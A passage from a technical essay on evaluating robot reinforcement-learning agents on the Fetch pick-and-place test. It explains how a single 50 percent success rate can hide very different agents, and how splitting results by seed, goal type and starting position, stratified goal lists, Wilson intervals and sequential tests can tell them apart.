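A user of the software package Stable Baselines reported a more complete failure in 2019. According to Lightrun's *FetchPickAndPlace not training using DDPG+HER*, a partial copy of the discussion, the user's agents learned FetchReach and FetchPush but failed "to learn anything" on pick-and-place, however long they trained. The user gave no success rate. If the agents had learned nothing, they would have scored about 4 percent, and a different problem must have stopped them before they learned to push in this task. One possible cause is that the posted settings don't discount future rewards. Andrychowicz and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.98, which makes each later step count 2 percent less than the one before. Without discounting, an endless series of −1 rewards has no finite sum, which can make the critic's estimates unstable.

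Researchers still use the Fetch test, and some descriptions of it leave out the table goals. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the task as placing an object at a location "in free space". A reader who didn't know about the table goals would probably assume that every success required a lift.

A physical robot can also push an object instead of lifting it, even when it has learned from examples of lifting. *Physics-informed Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning under Hybrid Contact Dynamics* (2026) tested a policy in 20 real pick-and-place episodes and measured how close the object ended up to the centre of the table. In one successful episode, the robot slid the object along the table to the target, although the demonstrations in its training data hadn't explicitly included this behaviour. Because the target was on the table, sliding solved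 the task and counted toward the success rate just as a lift would have.

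## Different agents that all score 50 percent

An agent that pushes but never lifts isn't the only one whose success rate would level off near 50 percent. These four invented cases would all produce that score on the standard Fetch test:

- Agent A is a pusher. It succeeds on 90 percent of table goals and 10 percent of raised goals.
- Agent B can push and lift, but unreliably. It succeeds half the time on every goal, high or low.
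- Method C is a way of training agents. Half of all seeds produce an agent that reaches every goal, and the other half produce an agent that reaches none.
- Agent D moves the block only by grasping it, and it can grasp the block only if it starts to the left of the gripper. It reaches every goal when the block starts on the left and none when it starts on the right.

Agent A is the imprecise pusher described earlier, which reaches raised goals only when they are less than 5 cm up. Method C is slightly idealised, because even an agent that does nothing succeeds in about 4 percent of episodes. Agent D scores 50 percent because the simulator is equally likely to place the block on either side. If it could also push the block perfectly from the right, it would score about 78 percent.

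Each case needs a different remedy. Agent A has to discover how to lift the block, and agent B needs a more reliable grasp. Agent D may only need more practice with the block on the right. Someone using method C could train several agents and keep one that works.

### Why more test episodes don't help

Suppose an evaluator tests agent A and records only whether each episode succeeded. Half the goals are on the table, so the agent's probability of success in a random episode is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = ½. Agent D's is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, and agent B's is ½ by definition.

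The simulator draws each episode independently, so for all three agents the number of successes in 190 episodes behaves like the number of heads in 190 tosses of a fair coin. It will usually fall between 81 and 109. Running 19,000 episodes would bring the success rate closer to 50 percent, but equally so for every agent. No statistical method can use these results to distinguish the agents, because any given list of successes and failures is equally likely for all three.

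Method C has a success probability of one half only if the evaluator also picks the seed at random, because each trained agent either always succeeds or always fails. If the evaluator trains 10 agents, tests each for 19 episodes, and five happen to be good, the pooled result is 95 successes out of 190. Agents A, B and D could easily get the same result.

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) studies a general version of this problem, with a large collection of coins that each have their own unknown probability of heads. If someone tosses every coin t times, the results depend only on the first t moments of these probabilities, meaning their average, the average of their squares, and so on up to the average of their t-th powers. With one toss per coin, only the average matters. In the Fetch test, each combination of target and starting position is like a coin,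 and the agent's chance of success is its probability of heads. The simulator draws a new combination for every episode, so the test tosses each coin once.

The evaluator therefore has to label each episode with its seed, the target position and the block's starting position. The software already supplies this information. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, the observation includes the block's position relative to the gripper along each axis. The sign of the initial y value shows which side of the gripper the block starts on.

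With these labels, the evaluator can separate the four cases in this order:

1. Tabulate the success rate for each seed.
2. Within each seed, tabulate it by goal type.
3. Within each seed, tabulate it by the block's starting position.
4. Plot success against target height.

### Splitting the results by seed

The evaluator splits the results by seed first because pooling different agents can make the other splits misleading. When pooled, the agents from method C succeed on 50 percent of table goals and 50 percent of raised goals, just as agent B does. The results by seed show that each method C agent scores either 0 or 100 percent.

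*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an agent from the algorithm that produces it, comparing the agent to a single rat and the algorithm to the rat's subspecies. The 50 percent in case C is an average over a population of agents, none of which scores near 50 percent.

This can happen with real training methods. For *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained agents on 59 simulated control tasks, running each of two common algorithms 100 times per task. On some tasks, the scores formed two clusters. When one of the algorithms was used to train agents to swing up a pendulum, 30 percent of the runs failed, and the average learning curve did not match any individual run.

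A similar split appeared when Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, retrained an agent that uses websites. The retraining was meant to make it click a filter it had been ignoring, and they measured how often it did so when it should. Five training runs gave rates of 81, 24, 86, 0 and 76 percent. The average is 53 percent, but no run came within 20 points of it. Five runs are too few to establish two distinct clusters. In a separate analysis with ten runs of their hardest case, a formal test for two clusters still gave only suggestive evidence (p = 0.07).

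Splitting results by seed also helps in interpreting a learning curve. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small language models on addition with hundreds of seeds in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), and tested them on numbers longer than those in training. At many model sizes, one group of runs succeeded and another failed. They point out that the average can rise because more runs succeed or because the successful runs get better. For a robot, a smooth climb from 20 to 50 percent could mean that every agent is improving, or that one agent after another is suddenly learning the whole task.

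With method C, five seeds will include both kinds of agent about 94 percent of the time, and three seeds will do so 75 percent of the time. Rarer failures are easier to miss. Patterson and colleagues describe an algorithm that failed badly in about 5 percent of runs on a simple navigation task, so about 60 percent of the time, none of ten runs would fail this way. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also warns about experiments with only three seeds.

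Averages over a few seeds are also unstable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm that differed only in their seed, split into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves were so different that they could have come from different algorithms. With method C, the average success rates of two such groups would differ by 40 percentage points or more about a third of the time.

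### What the median and the interquartile band can hide

Plappert and colleagues reported the median of five seeds. For method C, this median is 100 percent if three or more of the five agents succeed, and 0 otherwise. The same method could therefore appear to solve the task completely in one paper and to learn nothing in another. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, similarly criticise medians taken across tasks because scores of zero on nearly half the tasks leave the median unchanged.

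If the number of seeds is odd, the median is the score of an actual run. Gallouédec and colleagues used 21 seeds for their panda-gym experiments, and their median pick-and-place score plateaued near 50 percent, so at least one agent must have scored about 50 percent. Method C can't explain that plateau, but an agent like A, B or D could.

The interquartile band shows some of the variation between seeds. With five seeds, it usually runs from the second-lowest score to the second-highest. If method C produces two or three good agents out of five, the band covers the whole range from 0 to 100, which is a clear warning. But if it produces four good agents and one failure, the median is 100 and the band has no width, so the plot doesn't show the failure. One good agent and four failures would look like a method that never works. With five seeds, the band has no width whenever at least four agents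 get the same score, which happens in about 38 percent of experiments with method C. With 21 seeds, the band would have no width less than 3 percent of the time.

A wide band doesn't show whether the runs form clusters. Scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 and scores of 30, 30, 50, 70 and 70 both have a median of 50 and a band from 30 to 70. A narrow band shows only that the middle runs had similar scores. Five copies of any one of agents A, B or D would give a narrow band around 50 percent, because the band measures differences between seeds, not between goals.

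Another common summary, the interquartile mean, drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it for combining results from many tasks. Patterson and colleagues caution that on a single task it can discard the runs that reveal a problem. If 4 of 20 agents learned nothing and the other 16 succeeded every time, the interquartile mean would be 100 percent.

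Showing every run is safer. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend plotting all the learning curves and highlighting the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Agarwal and colleagues propose plotting the share of runs that score above each possible value. For method C, this share would stay at one half from 0 to 100, whereas for repeated copies of agent A, B or D it would drop from one to zero around a score of 50. With only five seeds, an author can list the scores.

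### Splitting by goal type and starting position

Once the evaluator has separate results for each seed, they can identify agent A by splitting the results by goal type. Agent A succeeds on 90 percent of table goals and 10 percent of raised goals, while agents B and D succeed on half of each. The evaluator can then tell B and D apart by splitting the results by the block's starting position, because D always succeeds when the block starts on the left and never when it starts on the right.

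In robotics, success rates often differ between starting positions. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on collecting training data for robots, tested one policy from 80 fixed starting states, 50 times each. The overall success rate was 86 percent. From most starting states the policy almost always succeeded, but from a few combinations of position and rotation it failed most of the time.

*No Need to Look!* (2025) mapped success rates in a similar way for a robot arm that finds and grasps objects by touch. In simulation, the researchers placed a can at 256 points on a grid and ran five trials at each. The arm succeeded in 83.1 percent of trials overall, but the map shows low success rates near the edges of the workspace and sometimes zero close to the robot's base. The researchers still take the overall rate as evidence that the object's position makes little difference.

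In the Fetch test, the evaluator can also map the results by plotting a dot at each starting position of the block and colouring it by outcome. The map can reveal weak areas that a left-right split might miss. For example, an agent that failed whenever the block started on the side nearer the robot, and succeeded otherwise, would score 50 percent on both the left and the right. The block never starts within 10 cm of the point below the gripper, so the dots fill a square with a round hole in the middle.

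Separating results by seed matters here too, because different agents can have different weak areas. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) tested several policies on a two-armed robot that had to choose which hand to reach with for an apple. From the same starting pose, success ranged from 15 to 95 percent depending on the policy. If half the Fetch agents could grasp only from the left and half only from the right, their pooled success rate would be 50 percent on both sides, like agent B's.

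A difference between starting positions doesn't by itself explain the failures. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026), a walking robot searched a building for named objects and succeeded in 30 of 66 trials, or 45 percent. It succeeded 58 percent of the time from one starting point and 33 percent from the other. But in seven of the failures from the worse starting point, the robot had entered an area excluded from the experiment or tried to walk through glass. Without those trials, the success rate from there was 42 percent. The robot also never found three of the objects from either starting point.

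### Plotting success against target height

A plot of success against target height shows whether agent A's successes on raised goals involve any lifting. The horizontal axis is the target's height above the block's resting position, from 0 to 45 cm. Table goals all have a height of zero, so they should appear as a separate point.

For agent A, this point is at 90 percent. The curve for raised goals stays near 90 percent at first, drops sharply just below 5 cm, and is zero from there to 45 cm. A higher target leaves less room for horizontal error. If the target is h centimetres above a block on the table, the block can be off to the side by at most

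√(25 − h²) cm.

The allowed horizontal error is 5 cm for a goal on the table but only 2.2 cm for a target 4.5 cm up. The smaller allowance hardly affects a pusher that usually stops within 2 cm of the right spot until the target is about 4.6 cm up. A less accurate pusher's success rate starts to fall at a lower target height, but both pushers' rates reach zero at 5 cm.

The curves for agents B and D are flat at 50 percent. If the evaluator draws agent D's curve separately for each starting side, one is flat at 100 percent and the other at zero. Method C gives a flat line at 100 percent or zero for each seed, and at 50 percent if the evaluator pools the seeds. The evaluator can therefore identify only agent A from the height plot alone, and still needs the tables for the other cases.

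The plot can show other limits. If an agent could lift the block only 20 cm, its curve would fall near 25 cm, because higher targets would be out of tolerance.

Wide height intervals can hide agent A's sharp drop in success at 5 cm. If the evaluator groups all raised goals between 0 and 10 cm, the plot shows only a 45 percent success rate for them. Intervals of 1 cm with an edge at exactly 5 cm would show the drop clearly. A standard test of 190 episodes has only about two raised goals per centimetre, so this plot needs more episodes or extra targets near 5 cm.

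The table shows the expected results for all four cases, assuming that every seed for agents A, B and D learns the same behaviour.

| Case | All episodes | Each seed | Table / raised goals | Block starts left / right | Success by target height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pusher | 50% | about 50% | 90% / 10% | 50% / 50% | near 90%, then a sharp drop to zero at 5 cm |
| B: unreliable on every goal | 50% | about 50% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | flat at 50% |
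| C: half the seeds succeed | 50% | 100% or 0% | 100% / 100% or 0% / 0%, depending on seed | 100% / 100% or 0% / 0%, depending on seed | flat at 100% or 0%, depending on seed |
| D: grasps from the left only | 50% | about 50% | 50% / 50% | 100% / 0% | flat at 50% |

### Repeating attempts at the same goal

Agent B is the hardest case to confirm because its results show no pattern in any of the splits. It may be unreliable everywhere, or its success may depend on something the evaluator didn't record. Testing it on the same goals more than once can help distinguish between these explanations.

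Suppose the evaluator picks many random targets and gives each agent two attempts at each one, with a new starting position for the block each time. Agent B succeeds twice on 25 percent of the targets, once on 50 percent and never on 25 percent. Agent A succeeds twice on 45 percent, once on 10 percent and never on 45 percent. Agent A's two attempts have the same result much more often because some targets are easy for it and others impossible. The evaluator can see this without knowing any target's height. Tian and colleagues use the same reasoning in reverse. If many coins are tossed twice each, and about a quarter land heads both times, a quarter tails both times and half one of each, then nearly all the coins must be fair.

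Two attempts per target aren't enough to identify the groups of targets. Agent A's pattern of 45, 10 and 45 percent would also appear if an agent had a 95 percent chance on half the targets and a 5 percent chance on the other half. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) explains why this ambiguity remains however many targets the evaluator tries. Two groups have three unknowns, their relative size and the success rate in each, but two attempts per target provide only two independent equations. Finding all three unknowns takes at least three attempts per target, and the evaluator still needs the labels to find out what the hard targets have in common.

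The result also depends on what stays the same between attempts. Agent D has the same 25, 50 and 25 percent split as agent B, because the block may start on a different side each time. If the evaluator keeps both the target and the starting position the same, agent D either succeeds twice or fails twice.

In the Fetch test, every agent repeats the same attempt when the starting positions and target are identical, because the policy takes no random actions during testing and the simulator computes the same motion from the same starting state. A hundred such attempts therefore provide no more information than one. Running the policy on a graphics processor can introduce small numerical differences, but an evaluator shouldn't rely on them as a source of variation.

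Repeating a target is informative only if the evaluator varies the block's starting position. The version of the simulator that galilai-group maintains has a reset option for setting that position. One could choose 20 targets and 20 starting positions and run every combination once, for 400 episodes. In a grid with one row per target and one column per starting position, each of agent A's rows would be either mostly successes or all failures, and each of agent D's columns would be either all successes or all failures. Agent B's successes would be scattered over the grid.

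Since nothing in the test is random once an episode begins, even agent B's scattered failures must depend on the exact starting conditions. The evaluator could move the block by a millimetre or two and run the same targets again. If many outcomes change, the agent probably has a fragile grasp that works or slips depending on tiny differences in how the fingers meet the block. Watching a few failed episodes would help confirm this.

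## Choosing goal groups and the number of test episodes

In a standard test, the number of goals of each type is random. A stratified test fixes these numbers in advance, which makes the results more precise and provides enough episodes of each type to show whether the agent has the skill.

An evaluator can build a stratified test in three steps:

1. Divide the goals into groups by the skill they demand, before testing any agent.
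2. Decide how many episodes each group gets.
3. Draw the targets and starting positions once, save them, and give every agent the same list.

### Where to draw the line between groups

Ideally, the goals are grouped so that an agent succeeds on nearly all the goals in each group or on nearly none. *Optimal Multi-way Decision Trees for Stratified Sampling in Online Controlled Experiments* (2026) gives the same advice for experiments on websites, where the outcomes within each group should be as similar as possible.

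In the Fetch test, the boundary should be at a height of 5 cm, the tolerance, rather than between table goals and raised goals, because a robot can succeed at the lowest raised goals by pushing. The pushable goals are then all the table goals and the raised goals below 5 cm, and the lifting goals are the rest. The pusher that scored 90 percent on table goals and 10 percent on raised goals scores 90 percent on pushable goals and zero on lifting goals, so it can't be mistaken for an agent that sometimes lifts. In ManiSkill's PickCube, the boundary would be at the default tolerance of 2.5 cm.

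The 5 cm boundary assumes that the block lies flat. A block tipping over one of its edges could briefly reach a slightly higher goal. An evaluator worried about this can report the goals between 5 and 7 cm separately.

Experimenters should choose the boundary before seeing any results, because otherwise they may be tempted to put it where the difference looks largest. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends writing down the definition of success before the test. It also recommends that someone other than the definition's author do the scoring, because this exposes ambiguous wording.

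### One goal list for every agent

A seed fixes both the block's starting position and the target. One can therefore make a goal list by resetting the simulator with seeds 1, 2, 3 and so on, without running an agent, and noting each target's height. The list consists of the first 95 seeds that give pushable goals and the first 95 that give lifting goals. This takes about 215 resets, and the goals within each group are distributed as in the standard test. Saving the positions along with the seeds is useful because a later version of the software may produce different goals from the same seeds.

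An experiment by Kress-Gazit and colleagues shows why agents should be tested on the same list of episodes. They tested two policies that folded shirts with a pair of robot arms, running each policy five times from each of five starting positions. The overall success rates were 72 and 80 percent. Both policies succeeded every time from three of the positions. From the other two, the first policy succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and the second in 5 of 10. If one policy had started mostly from the easy positions and the other mostly from the hard ones, the first would have looked far better just because of where it started.

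The fixed starting positions were useful again after the team reorganised its laboratory. The first policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four of the positions, but now it failed in all eight runs from the same four. Because the positions were the same, the team could suspect a change elsewhere in the surroundings.

A shared list also makes comparisons more informative if the evaluator keeps the result for each goal. Suppose two agents succeed on 95 and 105 of the same 190 goals. If the second agent reaches all the goals the first does plus 10 more, chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.002). If it gains 50 goals and loses 40, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.34). The averages are the same in both cases. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined claims of record scores on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated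 robot tasks. From the published averages alone, they could establish statistical significance for only 19.8 percent of the claims.

Researchers may gradually tune their agents to a fixed list of goals. Jiang and colleagues tested for this kind of tuning by drawing new starting states for LIBERO from the same generator and running 10,000 episodes per policy. Success rates changed by less than one percentage point, so the fixed list of starting states had done little harm. Another benchmark, CALVIN, always placed its blocks in the same positions. When the researchers varied those positions within the range used in training, one policy's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks out of five to 3.14. A goal list should therefore cover the whole range of goals, and an evaluator can draw a new one from time to time.

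### How a fixed mix makes the score more precise

The standard error of a success rate is roughly how far a test result typically falls from the agent's long-run rate. If each success counts as 1 and each failure as 0, the variance of a single outcome is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. With n independent episodes, the standard error is

√[p(1 − p)/n].

The 90/10 pusher has a success rate of one half, so the variance is 0.25. With 190 randomly drawn goals, the standard error is √(0.25/190), or 3.6 percentage points.

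This variance has two parts. The first comes from within the groups, because the pusher doesn't always get the same result on goals of the same type. For table goals this part is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and for raised goals it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The second part comes from the difference between the groups. Their success rates of 90 and 10 percent are each 40 points away from the average, which adds 0.4² = 0.16. In general, if group i has weight wᵢ and success rate pᵢ,

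p(1 − p) = Σ wᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p)².

For the pusher, 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16.

When goals are drawn at random, the score depends partly on how many of them are table goals. Using exactly 95 table goals and 95 raised goals in every test removes this variation and leaves only the within-group variance of 0.09. The standard error of the aggregate success rate then falls to √(0.09/190), or 2.2 percentage points. A test with random goals would need about 530 episodes to be as precise. The success rate for each group has a standard error of √(0.09/95), or 3.1 percentage points.

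*Reducing Estimation Uncertainty Using Normalizing Flows and Stratification* (2026) gives the general form of this decomposition. *Rank-Reliable Teacher-Guided Fitness Approximation for Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) proves that, for outcomes scored 0 or 1, a test with groups in their natural proportions is never less precise than a random draw of the same size. The two are equally precise for the agent that succeeds half the time on every goal. Its success rate is the same in every group, so its standard error stays at 3.6 points.

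Moving the boundary to 5 cm reduces the standard error further. The pusher's outcomes vary only on the pushable goals, which make up 5/9 of the standard distribution, so the variance within groups is 5/9 × 0.09 = 0.05. With 106 pushable goals and 84 lifting goals, close to their natural proportions, the standard error is 1.6 points.

With 95 of each, lifting goals are slightly overrepresented, and the plain average of the 190 outcomes would be about 45 percent. Weighting the success rate on lifting goals by 4/9 and the other by 5/9 recovers the standard score of 50 percent. Other weights would suit other uses of the robot. The standard error rises slightly, to 1.7 points, but the test has 11 more lifting goals, which matter most for finding out whether the agent can lift.

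For the same reason, the evaluator should be careful with Neyman allocation, the standard rule for making an average as precise as possible. It assigns episodes to each group in proportion to the group's size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. The pusher always fails on lifting goals, so their standard deviation is zero and the rule would assign them no episodes. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the standard deviations from early results, and *TS-Neyman* (2026) warns that this can waste episodes on groups whose early results happened to vary a lot. In this test, it would be worse if the rule assigned lifting no more episodes after a few failures in a row, since the agent might be able to lift now and then.

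### Twenty trials on a physical robot

The random mix of goals affects the score more in small tests. Suppose the evaluator tries the 90/10 pusher on a physical robot with 20 random goals. The expected number of table goals is 10, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Each table goal that replaces a raised goal adds 0.8 expected successes, or 4 percentage points. The mix of goals alone therefore gives the score a standard deviation of about 9 points.

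With 13 table goals and 7 raised goals, the pusher's expected score is 62 percent, and with the numbers reversed it is 38 percent. A mix at least this uneven comes up in about a quarter of such tests. Two laboratories could therefore report very different scores for the same robot because of the mix alone. Luck in the individual attempts gives the score a standard error of 6.7 points, and variation in the mix raises it to 11.2. Fixing the mix at 10 table goals and 10 raised goals brings the standard error back down to 6.7 points.

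### What zero successes prove

If an agent fails on every lifting goal in a test, it may still be able to lift occasionally. An agent with a true success rate of p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p for which this probability is 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Lifting goals tried, all failures | Highest true success rate still plausible (one-sided 95% limit) |
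|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 95 | 3.1% |
| 200 | 1.5% |

An agent that lifts the block in one attempt out of four could still fail ten times in a row. It takes 29 failures in a row to establish that an agent's success rate is below 10 percent, and 59 to establish that it is below 5 percent.

The common textbook interval, the success rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is useless here. With zero successes the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width, as if ten failures had proved that the agent can never succeed. The Wilson interval is a better choice for small samples. If p̂ is the observed success rate and z = 1.96, its endpoints are

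[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies automatically, lists the Wilson interval for every possible result out of 10. The interval is 0 to 28 percent for zero successes, 24 to 76 percent for five, and 60 to 98 percent for nine. The 28 percent differs slightly from the 26 percent in the table above because the Wilson interval is two-sided and approximate. The Clopper–Pearson interval is wider, reaching 31 percent for zero successes, but it is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95 percent of the time.

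Suppose a robot succeeds on 9 of 10 pushable goals and 0 of 10 lifting goals. The Wilson intervals are 60 to 98 percent for pushable goals and 0 to 28 percent for lifting goals, so they don't overlap. Even this small test is strong evidence that the robot does better on pushable goals, but it can't establish that the robot never lifts.

### How many episodes each group needs

The number of test episodes needed depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, uses 10 episodes per task and treats single-task results as coarse indicators, because success rates near 50 percent are then uncertain by about 30 points in either direction. It recommends at least 100 episodes per task for conclusions about individual tasks, which reduces the uncertainty to about 10 points. Detecting a small difference between policies requires more episodes. According to *Physical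 AI* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishing a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, at 5 percent significance and with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Many published tests use far fewer episodes. Papers on robot hands typically report 10 to 20 physical trials per condition without confidence intervals, according to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026). So few trials are enough to spot an entirely missing skill, but not to measure how reliable a partly learned one is.

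Dividing the goals further soon makes the groups too small. If an evaluator splits 190 episodes by goal type and by which of four areas the block starts in, the eight groups have about 24 episodes each. Zero successes in a group of 24 would still put the true rate below 12 percent. Adding five distance ranges would make 40 groups with about five episodes each, and five failures in a row are compatible with a true rate of 45 percent. With groups that small, it's better to merge them or run more episodes.

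Repeating the same episode doesn't solve the problem. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) ran each policy three times from each of 2,000 starting scenes. It averaged the three results for each scene before calculating its intervals, so it counted 2,000 starts, not 6,000. Similarly, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that claims about new objects depend on the number of different objects tested, not the number of attempts. A hundred attempts to lift one unfamiliar cup provide little evidence about cups in general.

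### Searching for groups nobody expected

An evaluator may not know in advance which conditions matter. Splitting the results by goal type, for example, would not reveal the weakness of the agent that grasps only from the left.

In a search for weak groups, some will look weak by chance. Five numbers describe the start of an episode in the Fetch test: two for the block's position and three for the target's. Splitting each number into a low and a high half gives five comparisons. Combining a half of one number with a half of another gives 40 smaller groups, each of which can be compared with the rest. If the agent's true success rate is 50 percent in every group, these 45 comparisons at the 5 percent level will produce about two false findings on average. The smaller groups have about 48 episodes each, and the worst of them will typically show a success rate of around 35 percent.

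Other tests can be split in even more ways. *ROBOGATE* (2026) searches for failures in pick-and-place across eight conditions, including friction, the object's mass and size, and its placement. The same kind of search with eight conditions would involve 120 comparisons and produce about six false findings.

The Bonferroni correction is a simple protection against false findings. It divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so with 45 comparisons, each would need a p-value of at most 0.05/45, or about 0.001. This makes even one false finding unlikely, but it can miss real weaknesses. A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false.

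*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) gives an overview of software that can search for groups. SliceFinder looks for combinations of features with high error rates and limits false findings. Domino uses patterns learned by a neural network to find groups that no one has labelled. For a test with only five starting numbers, scatter plots and a short list of splits are probably enough.

### Confirming a suspected weakness

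However a group is found, the evaluator should confirm it on episodes that weren't used in the search. Using the same data to find a group and measure its success rate, called double dipping, exaggerates the weakness, because the search picks groups where the robot was unlucky as well as groups where it is weak.

*SubROC* (2025) presents a method for finding groups on which a classifier performs unusually well or badly. The method splits the data into a search set and a validation set. It compares each candidate group's score on the validation set with the scores of 1,000 random groups of the same size, then controls the false discovery rate.

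*Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025) compared double dipping, which uses the same data to choose the groups and to measure them, with measuring the groups on an independent sample. It notes that an independent sample leaves less data for measuring the groups, and that Bayesian methods can generally use all the data for both steps if their statistical model is well specified. In a simulator, though, new episodes are easy to generate, so there's little reason to rely on the model being well specified. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), which studies how to search for unexpected behaviours of AI models without reporting too many false ones, still lists the reuse of data as an open problem.

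For the agent that grasps only from the left, an evaluator would notice the pattern in the first 190 episodes, write down the split, and run 40 new episodes, 20 with the block on each side. If the agent succeeds in all 20 episodes with the block on the left and none with it on the right, the two-sided 95 percent limits put its success rate above 83 percent on the left and below 17 percent on the right.

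If the new episodes don't show the difference, the evaluator should drop the finding. Adjusting the boundary and rechecking the same episodes would be another search, which would need another set of new episodes.

### How the Toyota Research Institute tests robots

Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) tested large behavior models, which learn many tasks from recorded demonstrations, at the Toyota Research Institute. Their study, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, is one of the most careful recent evaluations of physical robots. It included about 1,800 physical trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones. They usually tested each policy 50 times per task and condition on a physical robot and 200 times in simulation.

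All the policies started from the same set of initial conditions. On the physical robots, the testers ran every policy once from a given starting arrangement, in random order, before moving on to the next arrangement. They didn't know which policy was running. They restored each arrangement by matching the live camera view to a stored image of the scene.

Many statistical tests assume that every trial is an independent random draw, and fixing the number of trials per task breaks that assumption. Barreiros and colleagues consider the effect negligible. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, agree as long as each group has many trials. They see a greater risk when each trial has its own starting condition and all the policies are tested on the same set of conditions. If one policy tends to succeed where the other fails, the difference between their scores varies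 more than an ordinary test assumes, and the test will produce too many false positives. A paired test, which compares the policies goal by goal, avoids this problem.

Barreiros and colleagues tried to make their tasks hard enough that policies would succeed about 50 percent of the time, which leaves room for one policy to do better or worse than another. They could measure many of the effects they observed only with unusually large samples, and they warn of a significant risk that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

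Their intervals describe individual trained policies and leave out the randomness of training. A stratified test has the same limitation, so an evaluator who wants to judge a training method has to run the whole goal list for each training seed.

### Stopping a test early

Running 20 physical trials, then adding more only if the result isn't yet significant, can save money but invalidates an ordinary test. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that each look at the results is another chance for a false finding. With five evenly spaced looks at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false finding is about 14 percent. They developed a sequential test that allows a look after every trial and needs up to 32 percent fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. The evaluator sets the error rate and the maximum number of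 trials beforehand, and the test ends without a conclusion if the evidence remains weak.

These tests usually compare two policies, but they can also compare one policy under two conditions, such as pushable and lifting goals. The method in *Beyond Binary Success* is the easier one to follow by hand. The agent attempts one pushable goal and one lifting goal, and the evaluator updates a number E, which starts at 1:

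new E = E × [1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)].

Here r₁ is the result on the pushable goal and r₀ the result on the lifting goal, each 1 for success and 0 for failure. The evaluator has to set the factor ξ, between 0 and 1, before seeing the results of the pair. If the agent is no better at pushable goals than at lifting goals, E doesn't grow on average, and the probability that E ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. The evaluator can therefore stop as soon as E reaches 20 and conclude that the agent does better on pushable goals.

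With ξ fixed at ½, each pair in which only the pushable goal succeeds multiplies E by 1.5, so eight such pairs raise E to about 26. The 90/10 pusher would get there after about nine pairs, or 18 episodes. For the agent that is equally unreliable on all goals, E tends to shrink, because a pair in which only pushing succeeds and a pair in which only lifting succeeds together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The published method adjusts ξ as results come in to reach a decision sooner.

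Snyder, Badithela and colleagues applied their method to data from the Toyota study. When they scored each trial by how much of the task the robot completed, they needed about 70 percent fewer simulated trials than a test of fixed size. Such scores help compare policies quickly, but their average can also hide a missing skill.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* adds that an evaluator who stops a test early should report a confidence sequence instead of an ordinary confidence interval, which assumes a fixed number of trials. A confidence sequence is a series of wider intervals that remain valid whenever the test stops. Early stopping is also a poor way to show that a skill is missing. After nine pairs, the pusher has failed on only nine lifting goals, and even in a test of fixed size, nine failures would be compatible with a true success rate of 28 percent. An evaluator who wants to claim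 that the agent can't lift should still run all 95 lifting goals.

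## Finding out which skill produced each success or failure

Splitting the results by goal type shows which kinds of goal a robot reaches, but not how it reaches them. A robot can get the block to a table goal by pushing it or by grasping and carrying it. A robot that fails on a lifting goal may never have grasped the block, may have dropped it on the way, or may have been holding it in the wrong place when time ran out. The success rate counts these failures the same way, although each needs different training.

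In *Physics-informed Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning under Hybrid Contact Dynamics*, a physical robot slid an object to its target. The type of policy it used brought the object within 5 cm of the target in 10 of 20 test episodes. Other recordings of this type of policy show a smooth carry, a carry after a missed first grasp, and a failure in which the robot stopped in mid-air before placing the object. The published success rates don't separate slides from carries, so the 10 successes could include many grasps or only a few.

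With four checks, an evaluator can usually tell which skill produced each success or failure. Two of them need only a log of the ordinary test, so it makes sense to start with those.

### Whether the robot held and lifted the block

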